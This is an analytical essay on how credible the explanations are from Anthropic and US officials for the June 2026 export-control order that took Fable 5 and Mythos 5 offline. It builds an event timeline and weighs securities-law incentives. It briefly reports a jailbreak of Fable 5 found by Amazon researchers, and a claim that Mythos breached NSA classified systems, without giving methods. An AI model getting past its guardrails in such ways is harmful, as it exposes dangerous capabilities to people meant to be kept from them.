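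Anyone can apply that check to a restriction. If government pressure was real in June 2026, it should have affected other companies too, and it did affect OpenAI. Apple's complaint about the Digital Markets Act can be checked in a similar way, by comparing Apple with other large firms that offer assistants in Europe. If the companies differ, Apple should explain why, but the difference wouldn't prove its explanation false, because the act might burden some products more than others.

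These studies are about profits, and few could establish whether a particular explanation was true. They are better evidence of which way companies' explanations are biased than of how often companies deceive.

### What a false statement can cost

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) takes a model like Crawford and Sobel's and penalizes senders for lying. Senders still exaggerate, but the larger the penalty, the more a receiver can learn from what they say. Several American laws impose such penalties on AI companies, and their severity varies widely.

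The heaviest liability comes from the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Under Section 11, buyers can sue if that document, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from misleading. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive, so it can be liable for an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they show they investigated with reasonable care. Damages can't exceed the price at which the company offered the shares. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, put Anthropic's base offering at about $81 billion, so damages of even a small part of that would be enormous.

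US law treats a company's opinions more leniently than its factual claims. In Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A company therefore takes less legal risk by saying "We believe this model is dangerous" than by reporting a specific test result.

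Rule 10b-5 bans deception in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. It can cover a blog post about a restricted model, even though the post is not part of a prospectus. Investors who sue under the rule must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they relied on it. Courts often presume reliance when shares trade on a large public market, because the price reflects what the company has said. Anthropic's shares had no such market until 19 November 2026. A false explanation for a restriction is therefore legally riskier for Anthropic now than it would have been in April or June, so its future explanations deserve slightly more weight.

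California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

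The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must contribute in one of a few listed ways. These include giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition may not cover an attack that a criminal runs personally after using a model to find software flaws, so a false statement about that danger might not break this law. Yet that danger was a large part of Anthropic's stated reason for limiting Mythos Preview.

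The penalty is also small. Only California's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. The law's protection for employees who assess safety risks and report problems may be a stronger deterrent, because it makes a false statement more likely to come out.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against almost any kind of deceptive business practice. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

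The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is useful mainly because it can demand internal documents, which could show whether a company's private reasons matched its public ones. Outsiders may never see those documents unless the agency brings a case. An investigation does not prove that anybody lied, and a first violation usually leads only to an order about future conduct, with fines if the company breaks it.

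To make companies more honest, a penalty must also depend on whether what they say is true. If Anthropic expects trouble from the administration whatever it says, that threat gives it no extra reason to be accurate. Anthropic has told investors that it might face enforcement that similar rivals would not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). That is Anthropic's own view, and the FTC has sent demands to OpenAI as well.

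### What Anthropic told investors

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The company was therefore already preparing to sell shares when it explained the Fable 5 shutdown on 12 June. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on 26 October. Its cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. SEC staff do review such filings, but the main reason to trust one is that the people behind it can be held liable for what it says.

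Anthropic appears to have given investors the same reason for the June shutdown that it had given customers. The source is Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story about a version of the prospectus that Reuters saw before publication.

Repeating a claim doesn't normally make it more credible. Here, however, the company repeated its account after lawyers had four months to check it, in a document that exposes directors and banks to lawsuits. That is a modest reason to believe that the order caused the shutdown, but it doesn't show how serious the jailbreak was.

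Anthropic warned that its public positions had drawn criticism from influential politicians and might lead to investigations or selective enforcement. According to Stanciuc, the company listed its court case over the Pentagon's supply chain label, the possible return of export controls, the FTC's inquiry and the White House's framework for examining models before release. It did not name President Trump, and it said it expected to keep speaking out about AI policy. These warnings show that Anthropic thought future restrictions might come from Washington, but they can't show whether a particular restriction did.

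The filing is most useful on computing capacity, because it gives figures for a claim that companies usually make vaguely. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company depends heavily on outside providers and had committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for even if it goes unused. Deals to lease chips brought the total to as much as $750 billion. Many of its customers, by contrast, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

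The November amendment raised the total to about $895.4 billion, Rijo reported, including commitments made after the end of September. In it, Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing capacity under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. A company with spare chips would be unlikely to pay that premium, so the $5.0 billion is good evidence that Anthropic was short of capacity between July and September, when it moved Fable 5 in and out of its subscription plans. It is much weaker evidence about April, when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, because demand was growing so fast that the summer shortage may not have existed in spring.

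According to Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year and $9.7 billion, about four times as much, on computing and infrastructure for research and development. It could probably have served more people in those months by training less. This supports Willison's suspicion that the shortage was partly due to Anthropic's priorities.

### Why risk factors have a slant of their own

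Most of what Anthropic said about danger and government comes from the risk factors, the part of a prospectus where a company lists what could go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of them in a filing of roughly 300. SEC rules require companies to discuss the main risks of buying their shares. Lawyers also have a motive to write at length, because investors may sue over a risk the company left out if the shares fall, but are unlikely to sue over a warning that didn't come true. Courts have also long held that specific warnings can protect a company from lawsuits over optimistic forecasts. Congress created a stronger protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so a company selling shares to the public for the first time relies even more on its warnings.

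The mere presence of a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that the company is worried. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies routinely warn of changes in government policy, especially if they sell to the government. A worried company and a calm one with the same law firm might well print the same paragraph.

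Nolan and Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing in nearly opposite ways. Nolan thought it contained "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company going public, including a warning that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. They were probably comparing the filing with different things. It is alarming compared with other companies' prospectuses but rather tame compared with Anthropic's own essays and interviews.

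The prospectus is weak evidence that Anthropic's models are dangerous, because a company faces far more liability for understating a risk than for overstating it. If Anthropic exaggerated the threat from Mythos Preview in April, its lawyers had good reason to leave the exaggeration in the risk factors in October. The prospectus is better evidence on subjects where overstatement would also have hurt the company, such as revenue, and on past events that other people can check.

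A company's risk factors can mislead by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook told investors that improper access to users' data could harm its business when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue over that wording. Readers of a prospectus should therefore check whether a risk described with "may" or "could" has already occurred.

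Rijo reported that Anthropic added a warning in a November amendment about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling increasingly powerful models. The company said it may "imminently" meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Eight days later, in a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Between those dates, the outside evaluator METR published its own estimate of the speed-up. The first wording may have been accurate on the day, and it did include "imminently", but anyone who took "may" to mean a remote possibility would have been wrong within about a week.

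Readers can often learn more from changes between versions of a text than from the text itself. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared American companies' regular reports from 1995 to 2014 with each company's earlier ones. Companies that changed their wording a lot later had worse returns than companies that mostly copied the previous text, and changes in the risk factors were especially informative. Investors were slow to notice, presumably because few people reread boilerplate.

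The same method could help with the events of June. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an explainer from an investment software firm, says that a company must publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic submitted its first draft eight days before it launched Fable 5 and eleven days before the government's order. Comparing that draft with the October text would show how the company described its chip supply, its limits on Mythos Preview and its relations with Washington before it had to explain a shutdown.

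## Putting the events in order

Dates can rule out some explanations before anyone has to guess at motives. A table makes the dates easier to compare. Each row can cover one event and show when it happened, who says so, whether a document supports the claim, and when the claim became public.

### Filling in the columns

Times can't be put in order reliably without their time zones. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of an entry in Anthropic's service log, dates the suspension notice to 12:50 a.m. on 13 June. A longer list from IsDown, which tracks outages, gives the time as 00:50 UTC (international standard time) but puts it under 12 June. If that date were also in UTC, the suspension would have happened on the evening of 11 June in Washington, about 20 hours before the order, which would contradict Anthropic's explanation. The list seems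 to group entries by American date while giving times in UTC, so the notice went up at 8:50 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It was then almost 2 a.m. on 13 June in London, which may be why *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, dates the suspension a day after the order.

Some reports omit the time zone. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said that officials first asked for Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, around noon on 12 June and reached him by phone within 75 minutes. If the person meant noon in California, where Anthropic is based, Amodei joined at about 4:15 p.m. Eastern, barely an hour before the letter arrived. Noon in Washington is more likely, because Axios reported that the government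 called the company at 1 p.m. Eastern.

The column for who made each claim should show which side an unnamed source was on and whether several outlets may have relied on the same person.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. The letter shows what he ordered, but not what officials had told Anthropic by phone that afternoon. The end of the dispute is better documented. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) quoted a second letter from Lutnick on 26 June, the day he sent it. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Reuters saw a third letter, which lifted the controls.

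The date a claim became public helps in judging it, because people find it harder to tailor a story before they know how events will turn out. On the night of the order, Axios published an official's claim that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the models. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports a US official's claim that Lutnick phoned Amodei to warn him about the letter, but it came out on 3 July, after the dispute had ended. That official may well be right, but had three weeks to decide how to present the events.

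### From launch to return

All times here are Eastern. The last column gives a date by which the claim was public, though somebody may have reported it earlier.

| When | Event | Who says so | Document | Public by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Launch post | 9 June |
| 9–11 June | Amazon tells Anthropic about the jailbreak | Herrera and Nolan | None public | 18 June |
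| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, talks to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | People familiar with Amazon, in Herrera and Nolan | None public | 18 June (contact with the White House: 13 June) |
| 12 June, morning | Senior officials meet about Fable 5 | Unnamed officials, in Cai and Haslett | None public | 13 June |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down | Anthropic source, in Axios | None public | 14 June |
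| 12 June, afternoon | Amodei takes part in three calls with officials | Unnamed officials, in Cai and Haslett | None public | 13 June |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives | Anthropic; a US official confirmed the letter but not the minute | The letter | 12 June |
| 12 June, 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts notice of the suspension | Anthropic | Service log | 12 June |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering Simon Willison's script | Willison | His log | 13 June |
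| 14–16 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington | Source familiar with Anthropic, in Herrera and Nolan | None public | 18 June |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets chosen US organisations use Mythos 5 | Both sides | Second letter | 26 June |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | Both sides | Third letter | 30 June |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Anthropic | Dated update | 1 July |

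None of the rows for the three days between the launch and the letter has a public document. The two sides disagree most about those days, especially the afternoon of 12 June.

### Where the accounts disagree

Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., while Herrera and Nolan say it arrived just after 5. Axios reports that the government sent it at about 5:30, which must be approximate because a letter can't arrive before it is sent. No explanation for the shutdown depends on a difference of a few minutes, so this discrepancy can stay unresolved.

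The disagreement over when the 90-minute deadline began matters more. In Axios' account, it began with the 1 p.m. call and expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead starts the 90 minutes from the letter, which would give Anthropic until about 6:50 p.m. But Fable 5 was still answering Willison three hours after that, and Anthropic later wrote that the order took effect immediately, which rules out a grace period. The Decoder was summarising Axios and seems to have merged two events. Axios' sequence is more plausible, and it means Anthropic let the deadline pass before any legal order existed.

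A senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that the export controls came "after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that there had been no begging or asking, only the deadline. The letter came about four hours after the first call, so officials had time to talk for hours, but the timing doesn't show what they said. Another official told Axios that the hours of talks took place "early Friday". That is hard to reconcile with officials first asking for Amodei around noon, unless they were already speaking to other people at Anthropic.

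Accounts also differ on how Amazon's warning reached the government. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought up the jailbreak during a scheduled call about something else, and that White House officials then sent him to Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was answering a request for feedback from the administration. Nobody has published the date of that request. If officials made it during Jassy's call, the two accounts are consistent. If they made it before he raised the problem, they were already looking into Fable 5 before Amazon's warning.

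Accounts of the talks in Washington conflict mainly because reporters wrote at different times. On 15 June Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) named three senior Anthropic technical staff whom the Commerce Department planned to meet that day. A planned meeting shouldn't go into a timeline until someone confirms it happened. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) did so in general terms three days later. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had ended in an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. By 26 June Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* was describing intense, daily talks, so the impasse evidently didn't last. The US official who spoke to Axios in July said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes to the models inadequate and that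 the company then made more.

Reporters also counted the length of the suspension differently. The controls were in force for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and most users waited until 1 July to get Fable 5 back. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds the 18 days down, though two weeks is about right for the organisations that got Mythos 5 back after the letter of 26 June. Sobhan rounds up to "about three weeks", and S&P Global came closest with roughly two and a half weeks. Axios wrote of a 20-day showdown, which is correct if 12 June and 1 July both count as full days.

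### What the order of events can prove

A later event can't have caused an earlier one, but accounts of a quarrel often mix up what started it and what made it worse. *They screwed us* lists Anthropic's blog post dismissing Amazon's report among the things that made the quarrel worse. Anthropic wrote the post after the letter arrived, so the post can't have been a reason for the order, though it may have made the suspension longer.

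People act on what they expect, so a planned event can affect what happens before it. The plan to launch Fable 5 on 9 June could have caused something that happened on 5 June, even though the launch itself couldn't have. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the planned date. For important events, it helps to add a row for when each side learned they were coming.

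Showing that one event caused a later one is much harder. Jassy made his calls the day before the order, but others were also worrying officials. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted the administration on Thursday evening and Friday morning. TechSpot reported that Senator Mark Warner quoted NSA director Joshua Rudd as telling a briefing on 11 June that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. No government agency had confirmed the break-in. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a senior official who blamed Anthropic's reaction to the warnings, which would make the phone calls of 12 June the decisive event.

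Closeness in time is still some evidence. Suppose officials had already decided on export controls and would have imposed them on a random day in the three weeks after 2 June, whatever Amazon did. The chance of their picking 12 June would be 1 in 21, or about 5%. If Jassy's calls prompted the controls, the chance of officials acting the next day might be 50%. The likelihood ratio is then about 10 in favour of the calls having mattered. But the launch itself might have led officials to act within a week, in which case the chance of 12 June is 1 in 7 and the ratio falls to 3.5.

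Even a high ratio wouldn't show that the calls were the main reason for the order. The calls might only have determined when officials issued an order they already wanted.

### Did the NSA want controls before the launch?

Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the NSA was pushing the administration for emergency export controls before Anthropic launched Fable 5. The agency collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. If the Post's report is right, some officials wanted controls before Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak.

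The push may have come before the launch, but it was reported after the order. The Post's account appeared on 15 June, according to Kim (2026) in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*. It relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper. Reporting that the government was already close to acting makes Amazon's warning look less important, which would suit Amazon.

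The Post's account starts with an earlier dispute over Project Glasswing. Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations it wanted to add to the programme, then disclosed that roughly 50 others already had access. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's* reported that Wired later identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied having such ties. Duncan writes that officials considered export controls then, but held off after Anthropic revoked the company's access.

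If all this is true, the jailbreak can't explain why the NSA first wanted controls, because Amazon's researchers found it in a model that Anthropic had not yet released. The planned launch or the Glasswing dispute could explain it. But the NSA's wish was not enough in early June, because the administration heard it and did not impose controls. Something changed officials' minds by 12 June. It could have been the launch, Amazon's warning, the briefing or Anthropic's response on the phone.

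The earlier dispute could still have been part of the reason. Officials who already distrusted Anthropic may have needed less evidence to act against it. Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* quotes Wired as saying that the earlier concerns "appear to have compounded" when Amazon raised its findings. That seems the most sensible reading, but the order of events is equally consistent with the government reacting the same way to any company.

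The report should also affect how much weight readers give the NSA's later judgement. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had proof. If the NSA had already wanted controls for weeks, it was not a neutral judge of whether the findings justified them, though it may have been the most competent one available.

Whether Anthropic had any warning depends partly on the same dispute. The White House told Axios that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over the telecommunications company a couple of weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic said it had cut off that customer without any such threat, and Wired reported the same. If there was a threat, it concerned a different problem and an earlier model, but Anthropic would have learned from it that officials were willing to use export controls,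 and the 12 June order should have surprised it less.

### How Anthropic's account holds up

The timeline strongly supports Anthropic's main claim that the order caused the shutdown. Both sides agree that officials wanted the models offline that afternoon and that Anthropic kept them running. It removed them only after the letter, within about four and a half hours. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces a 9:26 p.m. notice in which Amazon's cloud service said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users. The software company Notion had switched off Fable 5 in its own product by 11:04 p.m., according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). These records are good evidence of when the shutdown happened, but they don't independently confirm the reason, because both companies would have learned it from Anthropic.

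The models' return fits the same explanation. Lutnick's letter of 26 June did not mention Fable 5, and Anthropic brought back only Mythos 5, for the organisations he had approved. Fable 5 returned the day after he lifted the controls. If Anthropic had secretly lacked chips, it would be an odd coincidence for the shortage to ease twice just as the government gave permission.

The US official who spoke to Axios in July gave an account that may change the explanation for why Americans lost access. According to the official, Amodei phoned Lutnick on the night of 12 June after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If Lutnick said this, the government wanted the models off for everybody, and Anthropic's inability to check nationality was less of an accident than the company's statements suggest. But the account comes from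 one unnamed official, speaking weeks after the call.

Several other parts of Anthropic's account come from only one side. Only Anthropic says that the government had given it just verbal evidence by the time of its statement. The 1 p.m. deadline and the claim that officials gave no details of the threat both come from unnamed people on Anthropic's side. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a different version under his own name on 13 June, saying that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. Both could be describing the same calls, since Amodei could have refused to withdraw the model that day while offering to keep working on the problem.

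Anthropic's side has also given two versions of the government's view of the launch. At first, a source close to the company told Axios that the government did not object to the release of Fable 5. By 15 June, Axios was reporting that Anthropic said it had received explicit approval. The government's change of mind would be more abrupt if it had approved the release than if it had merely not objected. An email from the days before 9 June might show which version is right, but neither side has published one.

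## What government statements add

Anthropic and OpenAI both blamed the US government for their restrictions in June 2026, so officials are in the best position to confirm or contradict them. But officials have interests too, and can invent a reason as easily as a company can. Readers can test a statement from either by asking what the speaker stood to lose by making it if it were false.

### What each kind of statement commits an official to

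A legal instrument, such as an order or a licence, commits the government most, because it changes what people may do and somebody has to sign it. It is excellent evidence of what the government did but weaker evidence of why, because officials write it to satisfy a statute. If a rule allows controls only where there is a risk of military use, officials will cite that risk in the order even if they had other reasons.

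Witnesses who testify to Congress commit a crime if they knowingly lie about something important, and members can ask them follow-up questions. But prosecutions are rare, and careful witnesses protect themselves by choosing words that are literally true, so their exact words are more reliable than what they seem to imply.

Lawyers need grounds for the factual claims they make in court filings, and the other side will look for errors. Miami Herald's *Trump administration denies unlawful retaliation in Anthropic AI blacklisting* (2026) covers the administration's response to Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's supply chain label. It reports that the administration denied retaliating unlawfully but acknowledged that agencies had moved to cut off Anthropic's products after the company resisted the Pentagon's demands. Almost any defendant would make that denial, and the word "unlawfully" makes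 it partly a legal opinion. The acknowledgement deserves more weight because it helps Anthropic and would be hard to take back.

Press statements take little effort to issue and can contain almost no information. While Fable 5 was offline, a White House spokesperson would say only that the White House "continues to collaborate with frontier AI labs" on shared approaches, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Social media posts take even less effort, and the author may not speak for the government. Posts can still be useful because they appear quickly, carry a date, and sometimes show a hostility that lawyers would have removed from a formal document.

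### The is-informed letter

American export rules mostly work through published lists of goods, buyers and countries. An is-informed letter lets the Commerce Department bypass those lists for a single company. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing wider restrictions.

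The letters are private partly because they concern one company's products and customers, and because publicity could warn a suspect buyer. The department chooses to keep them private, since it could announce the requirement in a public rule instead. Companies often reveal the letters they receive. In August 2022, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia told investors that the government had imposed a new licence requirement on its most advanced chips.

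Lutnick based his letter of 12 June on the export rule about foreign military intelligence and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging-technology power before.

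These grounds fit the order badly. The military-intelligence rule covers a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals from all countries, including close allies. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that power in June.

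A poor legal fit is a reason to doubt that the cited rule fully explains the order, but only weak evidence that the danger was invented. Officials in a hurry use whatever legal power is available. Mayer Brown's lawyers also thought public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the stated risk some factual basis.

### What officials said in June

The fullest on-record account from the government's side came from David Sacks, who posted it on X the day after the order. He had recently left his job as the White House's AI "czar" and co-chaired a council of science advisers. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces his opening, where he said he had talked to people inside and outside government and was giving "what I believe to be true". So he was passing on other people's accounts, and given that wording, he could be wrong about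 the details without having lied.

Sacks wrote that the administration had imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. It lifted them within 18 days, as he had suggested it would. Officials who mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic could have kept them in place longer, though customers, security experts and Congress were all pressing them to lift the controls.

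He also wrote that anyone who linked the order to the government's earlier disputes with Anthropic was wrong. He could not have known every official's motives, and he had taken part in those disputes himself. Herrera and Nolan recall that the previous October he had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

Sacks emphasised the jailbreak, whereas Lutnick had written about foreign military intelligence. The two reasons are compatible. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Sacks's argument that if Fable 5's guardrails fail, "you've exposed Mythos" to people who shouldn't have it, and those people presumably include foreign spies. Sacks's explanation therefore looks more like added detail than a replacement reason, by the standard applied earlier to Anthropic's changing account.

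Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, is consistent with his first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as saying that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the danger that the models would reach the wrong people), and he found appropriate safeguards in place. He did not say what Anthropic had fixed, but he mentioned its promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", which suggests that officials wanted more than a repaired safeguard. He also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

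### Kessler's testimony and Jassy's phone calls

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau runs export controls, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee to discuss the bureau's budget. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), he asked Congress to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and did not mention Anthropic. He discussed the order only because members asked about it.

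Rep. Pramila Jayapal raised a press report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had complained to the White House about the models before the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but S&P Global quotes him as saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own view of the risk of letting the model spread. This seems to contradict the reports that Jassy's calls on 11 June led to the order.

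Both can be true if the calls alerted officials to a problem and an evaluation then persuaded them to act. People usually say a decision was based on the evidence, not on what prompted someone to look for it. The evaluation would have had to be quick, because officials gave Anthropic its deadline the day after Jassy called.

Officials may also have evaluated the model earlier. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release, and the NSA reportedly wanted controls before then. If so, the calls may have affected only the timing. Kessler's answer would also be literally true if officials relied on the written report Amazon shared with them, or on calls from several companies instead of one.

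Asked whether his bureau had done an analysis, Kessler referred to CAISI, which is in another part of the Commerce Department, and said the government "makes its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models". His answer would be false if officials had simply taken Jassy's word. But it describes a general practice and doesn't establish, as a dated report could, that anybody assessed Fable 5 or the jailbreak before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

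Kessler is a more reliable source on procedure than on motive, because Lutnick signed the letter and White House officials took part in the calls. Even on procedure, his statement that the law required no review by other agencies may not settle the legal question. According to Rep. Liccardo's office, the four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick in June believed that the 2018 act requires consultation between agencies and a public notice before the department controls an emerging technology.

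A formal review would have left records of which departments agreed and why. It would also have given a formal say to the Pentagon, which helps review ordinary licence applications but was fighting Anthropic in court at the time.

### The government's own motives

That court fight is the main reason to suspect the order was partly a punishment. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon has said it has no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

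On 27 February President Trump wrote that Anthropic had "made a DISASTROUS MISTAKE trying to STRONG-ARM the Department of War", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reported. According to a summary by a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic argues that these actions punished it for speech that the First Amendment protects, according to Parloff, who covered a hearing in the case for Lawfare.

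The administration had already shown that it would use a national security power against Anthropic over a contract dispute, which makes retaliation a plausible motive for the June order. But a different department issued that order, more than three months later, and relations seemed to have improved in between. Anthropic had worked with national security agencies on the release of Mythos Preview in April.

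There is also good evidence of a real security concern. Just after the order, an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Less than two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and a source told Axios this was because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit that month. Officials applied the rule they had announced even to a company they liked, so they probably believed in it.

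Suppose there was an 80% chance that officials would ask for limits on the next such model if security concerns alone were enough to explain the first restriction. If they also needed a grudge, the chance might have been 40%, if only because they wanted to look consistent. The request to OpenAI then favours the security explanation by 2 to 1. Someone who thought retaliation very likely should now think it less likely, but still fairly likely.

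The government treated the two companies differently, sending OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order with criminal penalties after its launch. The reason may have been favouritism, or that Fable 5 was already public and Anthropic had kept it running past the government's deadline.

Officials may have had another security reason. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos. That suspicion would explain Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak. This statement doesn't refute the report, because officials may not want to share such intelligence with a company they distrust.

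On this evidence, security was probably the main reason for the order, and the earlier dispute may have contributed. Officials might have given a company they trusted another week to fix the problem, but only their private messages could show that.

### How a court found an official reason contrived

American courts sometimes reject an official explanation, and a well-known example also involves the Commerce Department. In March 2018, Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

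The request was real, and the dates looked right. The Justice Department had sent it in December 2017, three months before Ross announced his decision. But New York and other opponents sued, and the government had to hand over thousands of pages of emails and memos. Several officials also answered questions under oath.

This record showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office in early 2017. One of his aides looked for another agency to request it, trying the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office without success. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers became interested only after Ross himself contacted the attorney general. Commerce officials then contributed to the request, and the Justice Department declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

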